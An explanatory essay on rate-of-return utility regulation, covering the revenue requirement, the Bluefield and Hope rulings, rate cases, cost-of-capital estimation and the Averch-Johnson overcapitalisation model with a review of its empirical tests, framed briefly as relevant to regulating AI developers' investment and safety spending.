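# Rate-of-return regulation and its effects on investment and safety spending, from utilities to AI developers

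## How regulators set a firm's prices from its costs

Under rate-of-return regulation, also called cost-of-service regulation, a public authority adds up what it costs a firm to serve its customers, including a set return on the capital the firm has invested, and lets the firm charge enough to collect the total. In the United States, state public utility commissions regulate privately owned electricity and natural gas companies this way. Those companies serve three quarters of American customers, according to *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (2025), a University of California, Berkeley working paper by Dunkle Werner and Jarvis. The same model dominates the industry in most advanced economies.

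The usual case for rate-of-return regulation starts from natural monopoly. One set of gas pipes under a street can serve every house on it, and a second company laying its own pipes would add a great deal of cost without delivering more gas. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2016), a guide from the non-profit Regulatory Assistance Project, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1848 that London could have cheaper gas and water if competing firms stopped duplicating each other's works, and that competition in such trades gives way to monopoly anyway. The surviving firm can then hold back supply and charge more than its costs justify. Since households and businesses can hardly do without heat and light, governments regulate its prices. American courts accepted price regulation of grain elevators and warehouses in the 19th century, and the first states began to regulate electric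 companies around 1900.

The firm must serve anyone who asks and can pay the approved price, and it must meet government safety standards because its wires and pipes run through places where people live. In return, it usually faces no rival in its territory, and the commission approves prices that should cover its costs. People in the industry call this exchange the regulatory compact, though the term suggests a firmer promise than the law contains. The Regulatory Assistance Project points out that the US Supreme Court has never accepted the notion in its main line of cases on the subject, and that some regulated utilities have gone bankrupt because the revenue their regulators allowed did not cover what their managers had agreed to pay.

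### The revenue requirement

The central number is the revenue requirement, the total a firm may collect from its customers in a year. Jamison, in *Rate of Return*, gives the standard formula:

R = (B × r) + E + d + T

R is the revenue requirement. B is the rate base, the capital the firm devotes to its regulated service, and r is the allowed return, the yearly percentage the regulator lets the firm earn on that capital. E is operating costs such as wages, fuel and supplies, d is depreciation (the yearly charge for the wear and obsolescence of the plant), and T is taxes.

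The rate base is normally the plant's original cost minus accumulated depreciation, with some smaller adjustments. In a teaching example from the Institute of Public Utilities' *Handout on Revenue Requirements and RB/ROR* (2017), a utility has plant that cost 460, accumulated depreciation of 148 and other net deductions of 12, so its rate base is 300.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis use a larger example, a firm with a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8%. The firm may collect $800 million a year to pay its lenders and shareholders. The other figures below are invented for illustration.

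| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Return (8% of $10 billion) | $800 million |
| Operating costs | $1,000 million |
| Depreciation | $400 million |
| Taxes | $200 million |
| Revenue requirement | $2,400 million |
| Electricity sold | 20 billion kilowatt-hours |
| Average price | 12 cents per kilowatt-hour |

The commission also divides the total among households, shops and factories, so that few customers pay exactly the average. This division affects how much each group pays but not how much the firm collects overall.

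Part of the $800 million return is interest rather than profit. If the firm raised half its money from lenders at 6% and half from shareholders at 10%, $300 million would go to the lenders and $500 million to the shareholders. Customers also pay the $400 million of depreciation this year, and the rate base then shrinks by the same amount, to $9.6 billion. Unless the firm invests in something new, next year's return at 8% falls to $768 million. If a regulated firm stops building, its earnings will decline however well it runs its existing plant.

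### What counts as a fair return

The law does not fix the percentage. It sets a standard, which comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases.

The first concerned a company that supplied water to Bluefield, West Virginia. The state commission valued its property at $460,000 and allowed it a 6% return, or $27,600 a year. In *Bluefield Water Works & Improvement Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923), the Court struck down the order because 6% was too low on the facts of the case. It held that a utility may earn what investors generally make, at the same time and in the same part of the country, on businesses with "corresponding risks and uncertainties", but has no constitutional right to the profits of a speculative venture. The return must be enough, under efficient management, to maintain the utility's credit and let it raise the money its public duties require. The Court added that a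 fair return may become too high or too low as markets change.

The Court also faulted the West Virginia commission for giving too little weight to the cost of rebuilding the waterworks at 1920 prices, which were nearly double those of 1915. The Court abandoned that part of the ruling in the second case.

Hope Natural Gas, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, sold gas to distributors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. The Federal Power Commission, which regulated gas sales across state lines, began with the $52.0 million that Hope's interstate plant had actually cost. It subtracted $22.3 million for depreciation and the depletion of the gas fields, then added about $4.1 million for working capital and other items, to get a rate base of $33.7 million. Hope asked for a rate base of $66 million, based on the cost of rebuilding the system, and a return of at least 8%. The Commission allowed a return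 of 6.5% on its own rate base, or $2,191,314 a year. Hope was then earning at least $5,801,171, so the Commission ordered it to cut its yearly revenue by the difference, $3,609,857.

In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the commission's cut to Hope's rates. Hope wanted a return on the "fair value" of its property. The Court rejected this argument as circular, because the value of a regulated business depends on its earnings, which depend on the prices the regulator sets. The Court therefore told judges to look at the end result and leave the method to the commission. Setting rates means balancing the interests of investors and consumers. Investors should get a return in line with that of other enterprises of similar risk, enough to maintain confidence in the firm's finances and attract capital. Anyone who challenges a rate order carries a heavy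 burden of showing that its consequences are unjust.

This leaves commissions wide discretion, and the parties to a case fight over how they use it. The think tank Aii, in a 2026 paper that defends the present system, reports that since 2020 American electric utilities have requested an average return of 10.26% on shareholders' money and commissions have granted 9.69%. Including the lower return paid to lenders, the overall return averages 7.12%, somewhat below the 8% in the example above. The allowed return is a rough ceiling that the firm gets a chance to earn, but it may earn less if its costs run over or its sales fall short.

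### From filing to decision

A commission settles these numbers in a proceeding called a rate case, which the firm usually starts. Under the rules described in the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's leaflet *Ratemaking Process* (2012), a utility that wants to raise its basic rates must file the new prices and their start date, and must prove that the increase is justified.

In the Regulatory Assistance Project's typical schedule, the firm gives notice two months before filing its proposal with written testimony and exhibits. For the next three months, the other parties can demand documents and data from it. The commission's staff and outside groups (industrial customers, advocates for low-income households, environmental organisations) then file their own evidence, and the firm replies. Expert witnesses face cross-examination under oath in the sixth month. A hearing for members of the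 public and a round of legal briefs follow, and the commission decides nine months after the filing, though some cases go faster and others take far longer. The parties sometimes settle, which saves them the cost of a full contest. A party that dislikes the decision can ask the commission to reconsider and then go to court, according to *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles* by the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners.

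The commission measures the firm's costs and sales over a test year, twelve months that stand in for the years the new prices will cover. In Hope's case the Federal Power Commission used 1940 and added $421,160 to that year's operating expenses to allow for expected rises in wages, property taxes and exploration costs. Accountants can check a past year's figures, but those figures are out of date before the new prices begin, so some commissions accept a forecast. Pennsylvania lets a utility use the twelve months that begin when the new rates would take effect, according to the state's *Proposed Rulemaking* in the Pennsylvania Bulletin. *Today's ratemaking challenges for utility regulators*, an article in *Energy Regulation Quarterly*, describes a wider move in North America from past to future test years. A forecast keeps prices closer to current costs, but the firm writes it and knows its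 own business better than the commission does.

Once the commission has decided, prices stay fixed until the next rate case. Most American utilities file every two to five years, and a few have gone more than ten years without filing. This gap is called regulatory lag. Suppose the firm in the example cuts its operating costs from $1,000 million to $950 million the year after the decision. Customers still pay 12 cents, and the firm keeps the extra $50 million a year, before tax, until the commission resets prices based on the lower figure. If costs rise to $1,050 million instead, the shareholders lose $50 million a year. Without the lag, customers would cover all costs as they arose, and the firm would have little financial reason to control them.

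Lag disciplines the firm unevenly, though, because the firm mostly decides when it ends. Commissions can open a case themselves but rarely do. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, who studied rate cases of all the major American electricity and gas utilities over four decades, found that firms wait longer to file when the existing return is favourable. They also found that allowed returns rise quickly when the cost of capital goes up but fall slowly when it goes down.

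### Capital earns a return and operating costs do not

Under the formula, a firm recovers its operating costs at face value. These costs generally pass through to customers "without any markup", according to *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* (2026), an essay in the journal *American Affairs*. The firm recovers its capital spending through depreciation and also earns a return on that capital for as long as it stays in the rate base.

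A comparison shows the size of the difference. Say the firm spends $100 million on maintenance crews, and the commission has allowed for it. Customers pay $100 million, and that is the end of the matter. Now say the firm spends $100 million on a substation that will last 25 years. In the first year customers pay $4 million in depreciation and $8 million in return. The return shrinks each year as the substation depreciates, but over the 25 years it comes to $104 million, on top of the original $100 million. (The example is again an illustration, and it leaves out taxes and the fact that money later is worth less than money now.)

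Some or all of the $104 million compensates lenders and shareholders for tying up money for 25 years that they could have invested elsewhere. The firm's owners gain from building the substation only if the allowed return is higher than the return these investors require. That gap encourages the firm to use more capital than the job needs, a tendency economists call the Averch–Johnson effect. *American Affairs* describes the industry as a "spend more, make more" system, which is fair only to the extent that the gap exists.

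Whether a cost counts as an operating expense or as capital therefore matters a good deal, and it depends partly on accounting rules. Before 1923, Hope spent about $12.6 million drilling wells and, like the rest of the gas industry, booked the money as an operating expense. In 1923 West Virginia's regulator told the company to treat such spending as capital from then on, although the kind of work had not changed. Hope later tried to add the older wells to its rate base, but the Federal Power Commission refused, on the ground that customers had already paid for them.

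The Regulatory Assistance Project writes that "all regulation is incentive regulation", meaning that a firm will tend to do whatever is most profitable under the rules. The regulator of an industry that can hurt people therefore needs to find out three things. The first is whether the firm builds too much, since each addition to the rate base adds to its earnings. The second is whether it wastes money, since customers will repay an inflated cost if the commission fails to spot it in the test year. The third is whether it spends enough on safety, since the incentives that discourage waste can also discourage safety spending. Between rate cases, a firm keeps the $50 million it saves, whether by running its offices better or by skipping inspections. Replacing an old pipe usually counts as capital and inspecting it as an operating cost, so the firm may have a reason to prefer replacement even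 where inspection would protect people at lower cost.

People now ask these questions about AI developers because some writers have proposed regulating AI as a utility, and because developers are spending very large sums on compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) while competing to build systems that may be dangerous. Utilities have had regulated returns for more than a century. Such a return would change what an AI developer gains from adding compute, controlling its costs and paying for safety work.

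## Setting the allowed return, and why a generous one rewards too much capital

The gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital (the yearly percentage that lenders and shareholders require) determines how much a firm's owners gain or lose by investing. In an invented example, a firm with an 8% cost of capital spends $100 million on equipment that lasts two years. If the allowed return is also 8%, customers pay $58 million in the first year ($50 million of depreciation plus 8% of $100 million) and $54 million in the second ($50 million plus 8% of the remaining $50 million). To an investor who can earn 8% elsewhere, those payments are worth $100 million on the day of the purchase, so the owners break even. If the allowed return is 12%, the payments rise to $62 million and $56 million, which are worth $105.4 million on that day, and the owners gain $5.4 million. If it is 6%, they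 lose $2.7 million.

A regulator therefore has good reason to keep the allowed return close to the cost of capital, but nobody can observe that cost directly.

### Estimating what shareholders require

Loans carry a stated interest rate, but shares promise no particular return, so the regulator has to infer what shareholders expect. The usual tool is the capital asset pricing model, which spread through utility regulation after 1972, according to Biggar (2023), in *A re-examination of the foundations of the cost of capital*. The model assumes that investors can spread their money over many companies, so that one company's private misfortunes largely cancel against another's luck. They cannot escape the risk that all companies share, and they require extra return only for bearing that. In its standard form:

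cost of equity = r_f + β × (r_m − r_f)

Here r_f is the return on a safe investment, and r_m is the return investors expect from the stock market as a whole. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand typically use the yield on a ten-year government bond for r_f, so the bracket is the extra return investors expect for holding shares instead of the bond. Beta (β) measures how strongly the firm's shares move with the market. If beta is 0.9, the shares tend to rise or fall by 9% when the market rises or falls by 10%.

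Suppose the bond yields 4.6%, the market premium is 6% and the firm's beta is 0.9 (all invented figures). The cost of equity is 4.6% + 0.9 × 6% = 10%. If the firm raises half its money as equity and borrows the other half at 6%, its overall cost of capital is 8%.

Only the bond yield in that calculation is easy to check. Analysts estimate beta from past share prices, and the result depends on the years and comparison firms they choose. The market premium is an expectation about the future, and past returns are a poor guide to it. A consumer advocate's expert might argue for a beta of 0.7 and a premium of 5%, which give a return of 8.1%, while the utility's expert might argue for 1.0 and 7%, which give 11.6%. For a firm with $5 billion of shareholders' money in its rate base, that difference is $175 million a year before tax. Biggar counts the cost of capital among the most contentious issues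 in rate cases.

Biggar also objects that the calculation is circular, which is a more basic problem than the choice of inputs. The riskiness of a firm's cash flow depends partly on how much cash the regulator allows it. A firm with a comfortable margin can absorb a given shock more easily than one with a thin margin, so its beta is lower. The regulator therefore can't work out the cost of capital without knowing the allowed revenue, which it sets using the cost of capital. The Supreme Court found a similar circle in Hope's claim to a return on "fair value". Biggar proposes estimating one rate for the year's cash flow and another for the asset base at the end of the year, though he concedes that regulators may struggle to get the information. He also disputes the usual way of estimating the cost of debt, which looks like the easy half of the calculation, arguing that the market yield on a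 corporate bond does not give the correct figure.

If the regulator underestimates the cost of capital, the firm may underinvest or default, whereas an overestimate makes customers overpay but keeps the service running. Biggar notes that regulators who are unsure may therefore add a buffer. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of course notes on the economics of monopoly, gives the same reason why the allowed return is typically above the cost of capital.

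### What the firm does with the gap

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, worked out how a profit-seeking monopoly responds to such a gap. In their model the firm uses capital, K, and labour, L. (Labour can stand for fuel, maintenance or any other operating input.) It pays a wage w for each unit of labour and a cost of capital r on each dollar of capital, and it collects revenue R, which depends on how much it produces. The regulator caps the return on capital at s. These letters differ from those in the revenue requirement formula, where r was the allowed return. The firm's problem is:

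maximise R − wL − rK, subject to (R − wL)/K ≤ s, with s greater than r

The first expression is profit after paying workers and investors. The second is the limit that revenue left after wages, divided by capital, may not exceed s.

When the firm earns the maximum allowed return, R − wL equals sK, so its profit is (s − r)K. With an allowed return of 12% and a cost of capital of 8%, it makes four cents a year on every dollar of capital. It can raise its profit only by adding capital, and it will keep doing so as long as it can bring in enough revenue to earn 12% on all of it.

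The formal derivation shows what this does to the mix of inputs. Economists attach a price, λ (lambda), to the limit. It is the amount by which profit would rise if the regulator let the firm keep one dollar more than the limit permits. The firm then chooses K and L to maximise

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

At the best choice, a small change in either input adds nothing. Write R_L for the revenue from one more unit of labour and R_K for the revenue from one more unit of capital. The two conditions are:

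(1 − λ)R_L = (1 − λ)w

(1 − λ)R_K = r − λs

From the first, R_L = w, so the firm hires until the last worker brings in exactly the wage, as an unregulated firm would. The second rearranges to R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ). The revenue from one more unit of an input is its marginal product (the extra output it yields) multiplied by the revenue from one more unit of output. That last factor is the same for both inputs, so it drops out when one condition is divided by the other:

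marginal product of capital / marginal product of labour = [r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)] / w

A cost-minimising firm gets the same extra output from the last dollar it spends on each input, so the ratio of capital's marginal product to labour's equals r/w. The regulated firm's ratio is lower if λ is between zero and one, because the formula then subtracts a positive amount from r. The firm behaves as though capital were cheaper than it is, and keeps adding capital after a cost-minimising firm would have switched to labour.

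The overcapitalisation result depends on λ being below one, which the conditions above do not establish. In *Endogenous Capital Utilization and the Averch-Johnson Effect*, Rumbos credits Takayama (1969) with a rigorous proof of the result and derives a λ below one in a model where the firm adjusts its capital over time.

Averch and Johnson found a second consequence, which they applied to the telephone and telegraph industry. A regulated firm may enter another regulated market even if it loses money there. Suppose its cost of capital is 8%, and it invests $100 million in a new market where it can earn only 5%. If the regulator combines both markets in one rate base and allows a 12% return, the firm may collect $12 million more in total. It earns $5 million of that in the new market and collects the other $7 million from its original customers. After paying its investors $8 million, it is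 $4 million ahead. Averch and Johnson warned that such a firm could drive out competitors with lower costs than its own.

### How large the distortion is in a simple case

As a numerical example of the model, suppose output is √(KL), so that capital and labour matter equally, and revenue is proportional to (KL)^(1/4), so that a 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 2%. Suppose also that the cost of capital is 8%.

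With this revenue function, one more unit of labour brings in R/(4L). Setting that equal to the wage makes the wage bill a quarter of revenue. The other three quarters is left for capital and, at the regulatory limit, equals sK. One more dollar of capital therefore brings in R/(4K) = s/3. A cost-minimising firm would stop adding capital when that amount fell to r. The regulated firm continues until it falls to s/3, so its ratio of capital to labour is 3r/s times the efficient one.

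Without regulation this firm would earn 24%, so a limit of 24% or more changes nothing. The table sets the unregulated firm's capital at $1 billion and its price at 100.

| Allowed return | Capital | Capital–labour ratio (efficient = 1) | Cost above the minimum for that output | Yearly profit after paying investors | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% or more | $1.00 billion | 1.0 | 0% | $160 million | 100 |
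| 12% | $2.83 billion | 2.0 | about 6% | $113 million | 71 |
| 10% | $3.72 billion | 2.4 | about 10% | $74 million | 65 |
| 9% | $4.35 billion | 2.7 | about 12% | $44 million | 61 |

The extra cost is small relative to the shift in inputs. A firm with twice the efficient ratio of capital to labour saves a good deal on labour, which offsets much of its extra spending on capital.

The waste grows as the regulator becomes stricter. The firm's profit is (s − r)K, so a lower s reduces the profit on each dollar of capital, but the firm still wants as much capital as the limit allows, and a lower s allows more. If the allowed return falls from 12% to 9%, each dollar of capital has to bring in only 9 cents after wages instead of 12, so the same market can support a larger stock. Baumol and Klevorick (1970), in *Input Choices and Rate-of Return Regulation*, a survey of the early literature, described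 the result as paradoxical and discussed what regulators should conclude from it.

In the illustration, customers do better when the allowed return is lower. The price falls at every step down the table because the firm gives up more in profit than it adds in waste. The pull towards capital also weakens as the limit tightens. Under the 12% limit, the firm would still earn $102 million if it kept to the least-cost mix, so the distortion is worth about $11 million a year to it. At 8.1%, the distortion is worth about $1 million, for a firm with some $5 billion of capital. Waste in the model is therefore greatest where the firm gains least from it, and a modest risk that the regulator would object to the spending could outweigh so small a gain.

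Baumol and Klevorick also showed that regulation does not always lead a firm to produce more or to use a higher ratio of capital to labour. Economists had widely believed that Averch and Johnson proved it always does both. Averch and Johnson compared the regulated firm's mix of capital and labour with the cheapest mix for the output it has chosen. Without regulation, the firm would usually choose a different output, for which a different mix may be cheapest. In the illustration, regulation raises both output and the capital–labour ratio, but with other technologies and demands it may not.

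### A return equal to the cost of capital, or below it

When the allowed return s equals the cost of capital r, the firm's profit is zero however much capital it has, so it has no reason to overbuild or to economise. Bailey and Coleman (1971), in *The Effect of Lagged Regulation in an Averch-Johnson Model*, describe a firm under continuous regulation in this case as indifferent among all the production methods and output levels that let it break even. The model therefore cannot predict which of them the firm will choose.

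When the allowed return is below r, the firm loses money on every dollar of capital, and in the model it would prefer to have none. A real utility cannot leave, because it has a duty to serve and nobody will buy back the pipes it has already buried. But it can postpone new construction and patch old equipment instead of replacing it, since it would lose money by replacing even a dangerous pipe. If the allowed return were generous, the firm would gain by replacing pipes that were still sound.

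American utilities may have come close to this in the 1970s. Joskow (1989) recounts that they asked for much larger price increases after 1973 to cover unexpected rises in costs, and that their financial performance fell sharply because regulators resisted. Even if a commission sets a fair return in a rate case, the firm can earn less than its investors require if costs keep rising faster than the commission raises prices.

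### Where the assumptions fail

Averch and Johnson assume that the regulator watches the firm's return constantly and corrects it at once. Joskow disputed this assumption in a 1974 paper, *Inflation and environmental concern*, whose conclusions Israilevich and Kowalewski quote at length in *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987). After reviewing American regulation from the 1950s to the early 1970s, Joskow concluded that commissions mainly wanted to avoid conflict, and that increases in nominal prices caused it. A firm that could keep its prices level or cut them could earn "virtually any rate of return". So while costs were falling, the limit on returns often did not bind, and a firm kept whatever it saved by producing efficiently. Joskow expected the Averch–Johnson effect to matter when costs were rising, because firms then had to keep requesting higher prices, and each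 request brought a review of their returns.

The record in Ohio fits his account of when reviews happen. The state's seven large private utilities rarely asked for rate hearings between 1965 and 1968, when their average costs were falling, and asked for many between 1976 and 1982, when costs rose steeply. Israilevich and Kowalewski also estimated that the companies produced less efficiently in the later years. This supports Averch and Johnson less than it appears to, because their effect requires an allowed return above the cost of capital, and the rising costs that led utilities to seek hearings may also have pushed their returns below it. A sample of seven firms in one state is too small to separate the effect of regulation from that of rising costs.

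Regulatory lag also weakens the effect. If the firm in the table with the 12% return switched to the least-cost mix for the same output, its yearly costs would fall from $339 million to $320 million, and it would keep the $19 million a year until its next rate case. The commission would then reset the firm's prices on a rate base of $2 billion instead of $2.83 billion, and the firm's profit would drop from $113 million to $80 million (ignoring any extra sales at the lower price). The longer the firm expects to wait for the next case, the more attractive the switch becomes. Bailey and Coleman found that a short lag may leave the firm's choice unchanged, but that beyond some length the overcapitalisation shrinks as the lag grows. If s equals r, the firm loses nothing at the next case by holding less capital. Lag then leads it to produce at minimum cost, and in larger quantities than an unregulated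 monopoly would. A commission that set the return correctly and reviewed it only occasionally would do better than one that reviewed it all the time.

The model also assumes that the firm can substitute capital for other inputs. In the doctoral thesis *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, McKay (1978) describes how a power station can do this. Boilers and turbines that run at higher temperatures and pressures cost more but use less fuel. American steam stations of the time used between 8,000 and 14,000 British thermal units of heat to make a kilowatt-hour, so the best needed about 43% less fuel than the worst. A utility subject to the Averch–Johnson effect would pay for more efficiency than the fuel savings justified. It might also prefer coal to gas, because coal needs more handling equipment, or build a plant when it could have bought power from a neighbour. McKay points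 out that any of these choices might also be the cheapest, depending on fuel supplies and transmission lines that an outsider knows little about.

In Rumbos's model, the firm can also hold more equipment and run it less hard. Its capital stock then grows while the distortion between capital and labour shrinks, so a researcher who looks only at the ratio of the two inputs may miss much of the waste.

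Finally, the firm in the model maximises profit alone. Baumol and Klevorick found that if a firm maximises sales revenue instead, regulation leads it to use more labour relative to capital. Managers may well have aims besides profit, so the direction of the bias depends on who runs the firm as well as on the percentage the commission allows.

### Useless and overpriced equipment

The Averch–Johnson effect concerns equipment that does useful work, although people often use "gold plating" for any excess capital in a utility. In the illustration with a 12% return, the last dollar of capital costs eight cents a year and brings in only four cents of revenue, but it still saves labour or adds output. The firm would not buy useless equipment, because productive equipment enlarges the rate base by just as much and also brings in revenue.

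That changes if the firm can sell more only by cutting its price so far that its total revenue falls, as may well happen to a company selling a necessity. Adding productive capital would then raise output but reduce revenue. *The Averch-Johnson Effect* explains that such a firm may prefer capital that produces little or nothing, because it raises the permitted profit without adding to sales.

Spare generating capacity is a borderline case. Utilities need some to cover breakdowns and maintenance, and engineers long used rules of thumb such as 15% of peak demand. McKay classes capacity beyond a reasonable reserve as gold plating at worst, not as the Averch–Johnson effect, because an idle generator saves no fuel.

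A firm can also pay too much for equipment it needs. An unregulated firm's profit falls when its suppliers raise their prices. *Regulation and Conspiracy* (1965), an article in the *American Economic Review*, observes that input prices often help determine the profit a regulated utility may earn. If a utility pays $120 million for a generator worth $100 million, and the commission accepts the price, the extra $20 million goes into the rate base. At an allowed return of 12% and a cost of capital of 8%, the owners gain an extra $800,000 in the first year by overpaying.

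An auditor can identify an idle generator from its running hours and can check a purchase price against what other utilities paid. Excess capital is harder to detect in a plant that is well built and heavily used. To show it, the regulator would have to work out what alternatives the firm had when it decided to build, and which fuels it could reasonably have expected to buy, and at what prices, over the plant's life.

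## Testing whether regulated firms have overbuilt

American utilities' yearly spending on transmission and distribution more than doubled between 1997 and 2017, after inflation, according to Dunkle Werner and Jarvis. Some of that money replaced ageing equipment and some prepared the grid for cleaner power, so the increase alone does not show that the companies overbuilt. To show that, an economist has to compare what a company built with what it would have built if its allowed return had not exceeded its cost of capital, but only what it actually built is observed.

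Economists have tried to get around the problem in two ways. In the 1970s they checked whether individual power stations had too much capital for the fuel they burned. More recently they have followed the same companies across decades of rate cases to see whether those companies add more capital when the allowed return goes up.

### What overbuilding would look like in a power station

Power stations are a convenient test case because their output is easy to measure and their main running cost is fuel. Researchers can judge a station's efficiency by its heat rate, the fuel energy it needs to generate one kilowatt-hour, and ask whether the owner spent more to lower the heat rate than the fuel savings were worth.

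In 1967 the Merrimack station, one of the plants in McKay's data, generated 834 million kilowatt-hours, using 9,805 British thermal units (BTU) of fuel for each and paying 34.3 cents per million BTU. Using 100 BTU less per kilowatt-hour would have saved it about $28,600 a year. At a cost of capital of 8%, and ignoring wear, that saving would justify spending up to $357,000 on better equipment. The station was overbuilt if the last 100 BTU of improvement had cost the owner more than that, say $500,000, and underbuilt if the owner had turned down a further 100 BTU of improvement for less, say $200,000.

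In general, a cost-minimising firm improves the heat rate until

P × Q = r × c

where P is the price of fuel, Q is the station's yearly output, r is the cost of capital and c is the capital cost of lowering the heat rate by one more unit. The left side is the fuel saved in a year and the right side is the yearly cost of the equipment that saves it. A firm subject to the Averch–Johnson effect carries on past this point, so that P × Q is less than r × c.

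Three of these quantities are fairly easy to find. The fourth, c, is harder because utilities reported what their plants cost, not what slightly better plants would have cost. All the early researchers relied on federal reports that gave little more than each plant's output, fuel use, fuel price and total cost.

Even a perfect estimate of c would miss some overbuilding. A utility runs its cheapest generators first, so an over-efficient new station runs often and looks like a sensible purchase, while the surplus shows up at older stations that stand idle or close early. But old stations also close early when technology improves faster than expected, and McKay doubted that researchers would ever be able to tell the two causes apart.

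### The power-station studies of the 1970s

Courville (1974) ran the first formal test in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* and reported that a cross-section of power plants "strongly confirmed" the Averch–Johnson proposition. According to McKay, the sample consisted of new steam plants from 1948 to 1966, in four groups by age. For each group, Courville estimated how much a plant's yearly output rose with its total cost and with the fuel it burned. He then compared the extra output from a dollar of capital with that from a dollar of fuel. A cost-minimising firm would make them equal, but he found that capital yielded less, which suggested the firms had bought too much of it.

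McKay argued that this calculation did not fit the way a power station works. A station's yearly output is very nearly proportional to the fuel it burns, and Courville's own figures implied that 1% more fuel gave about 0.97% more electricity. Capital could therefore account only for the small differences in how well plants converted fuel, and a plant's total cost is a poor measure for that purpose because it combines size with quality. Large plants convert fuel more efficiently than small ones, but a utility chooses a plant's size to suit its whole system, for reasons that plant data don't show.

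To check this, McKay related the heat rates of plants built between 1960 and 1966 to their cost per megawatt, which removes most of the influence of size. Cost per megawatt explained only 0.4% of the variation in heat rates, so Courville had mainly measured the size of the plants.

The result also depended on which data were used. When McKay rebuilt the sample from the published description, using each plant's first full year of operation, the test for excess capital was inconclusive. He came close to the original figures only when he used each plant's best year instead. Courville had excluded the plants of 1956–1959, which gave drastically different results, and attributed the difference to price-fixing among makers of electrical equipment in those years. That explanation may be right, but his strong conclusion still rests on only three of the four groups of plants.

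Spann tested for overbuilding less directly, by using the shares of revenue that went to capital and fuel to estimate λ, the value to the firm of one more dollar of permitted profit. If λ is zero, the profit limit does not bind and cannot distort the firm's choices. Spann found λ well above zero and concluded that the firms had chosen an inefficient mix of inputs.

McKay rebuilt this sample too, and got a λ of 0.58. One of his two objections to reading this as evidence of overbuilding concerns taxes. A utility pays property tax on its plant and income tax on the return to shareholders, so taxes make capital more expensive and push the firm towards using less of it. A binding limit on returns pushes the firm towards using more, so the two effects may cancel. When McKay allowed for income tax, he found that at the 1% significance level the data were compatible with no distortion, even at the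 highest return in the sample and with property tax set to zero.

His other objection is more damaging. Spann's equation compares the cost of a firm's capital with the return the commission allows on it, and its estimate of λ can simply be the ratio of the two. If investors require 5% and the commission allows 8%, that ratio is about 0.6 however well or badly the firm has built. An estimate near 0.6 may therefore be no evidence about the firm's choice of equipment.

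Boyes applied a method similar to Spann's to plants from 1957 to 1964, with more careful statistics, and found that the rate-of-return limit did not appear to bind. McKay agreed with this conclusion but did not treat the study as support for his own view, because Boyes had described the technology in the same faulty way as Spann. Spann and Boyes studied different years, and Boyes included the period of the equipment conspiracy, which may be enough to explain why their results differed.

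### Petersen's test

Petersen (1975), in *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects*, used the model's odder prediction, that waste grows as the regulator becomes stricter. As the allowed return falls towards the cost of capital, the firm's costs and capital's share of them should both rise. In the previous section's numerical example, capital makes up half of all costs in the unregulated firm, two thirds when the allowed return is 12%, and almost three quarters when it is 9%.

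This test is clever because it doesn't require the researcher to know the cheapest mix of inputs, but it does require a measure of how strict each regulator is. Petersen used three. The first was whether the state valued the rate base at original cost, which he considered stricter than using replacement cost or "fair value". The second was whether the state had a statewide commission. The third was the return that shareholders actually earned, after some adjustments. Petersen reported that lower allowed returns went with higher costs and a larger share for capital, as the model predicts. According to McKay, the difference between original cost and fair value was in the predicted direction but too small to distinguish from chance, so the finding depends on the other two measures.

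Both of them depend heavily on Texas. McKay's list of the plants by fuel shows that only nine were in states without a statewide commission, and seven of those were in Texas and burned only natural gas. Of the 46 plants in states with a commission, four burned only gas. A gas plant is cheaper to build than one that can handle coal, and it was cheaper to run too. Texas's climate lets a utility leave much of its equipment outdoors. So the plants without state regulation would have had lower costs and less capital regardless of how they were regulated. Texan utilities also appear to have earned higher returns, which would distort the third measure in the same way.

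The choice of fuel could itself be a distortion, if regulated utilities picked coal because it let them own more equipment. McKay checked this by looking at Louisiana, which had both a state commission and plenty of gas. Its utilities overwhelmingly chose gas too. Louisiana is only one state, but it is the right comparison, and it suggests that utilities burned gas where it was plentiful.

### A recalculation with the right measure of capital

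McKay then ran his own test on 39 plants from the 1960s, in which the firm chooses the heat rate. To estimate c, he related the cost of each plant's equipment to the plant's fuel, the size and number of its generating units, and how far its heat rate was above 6,000 BTU, roughly the lowest possible with the metals of the time. He estimated that reducing that gap by 1% raised the cost of the equipment by 0.37%.

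By this estimate, a 100 BTU improvement at Merrimack, whose equipment cost $17 million, would have cost about $166,000. The fuel savings justified spending up to $357,000, which implies that the station had too little capital. At a cost of capital of 8%, the same was true of every plant in the sample. If firms made only random errors, half the plants should have had too much capital and half too little. That would require a cost of capital of around 17%, but earlier researchers had put it between 6% and 8%.

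Taken at face value, this means regulated utilities invested too little in efficiency, the opposite of what Averch and Johnson predicted. But the estimate of 0.37 is very imprecise, because plants of similar size had similar heat rates. If the true figure were 0.835, the upper edge of the margin of error, a 100 BTU improvement at Merrimack would have cost about $374,000, slightly more than it was worth. Across the sample, 24 of the 39 plants would have had too much capital at an 8% cost of capital, and 8 at 6%. McKay concluded only that the available data gave no evidence of a bias towards capital. That seems fair, but the conclusion applies only to the boilers and turbines of fairly new plants that ran most of the time. It does not cover unnecessary plants, badly sited ones or old ones that closed too soon.

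The 1960s may also have been a poor decade to examine. Electricity was getting cheaper to produce for most of the period these plants come from. If Joskow was right that the limit on returns rarely bound at such times, we would not expect much of an Averch–Johnson effect in those years, and failing to find one would be weak evidence about the 1970s, when costs rose.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis cite two later surveys of the research, from 1989 and 2005, for the view that the evidence for the effect was quite weak. Most studies had compared different firms or states at a single point in time, as Petersen did with Texas, used small samples, or examined individual plants even though the firm earns the return.

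### Following the same companies over four decades

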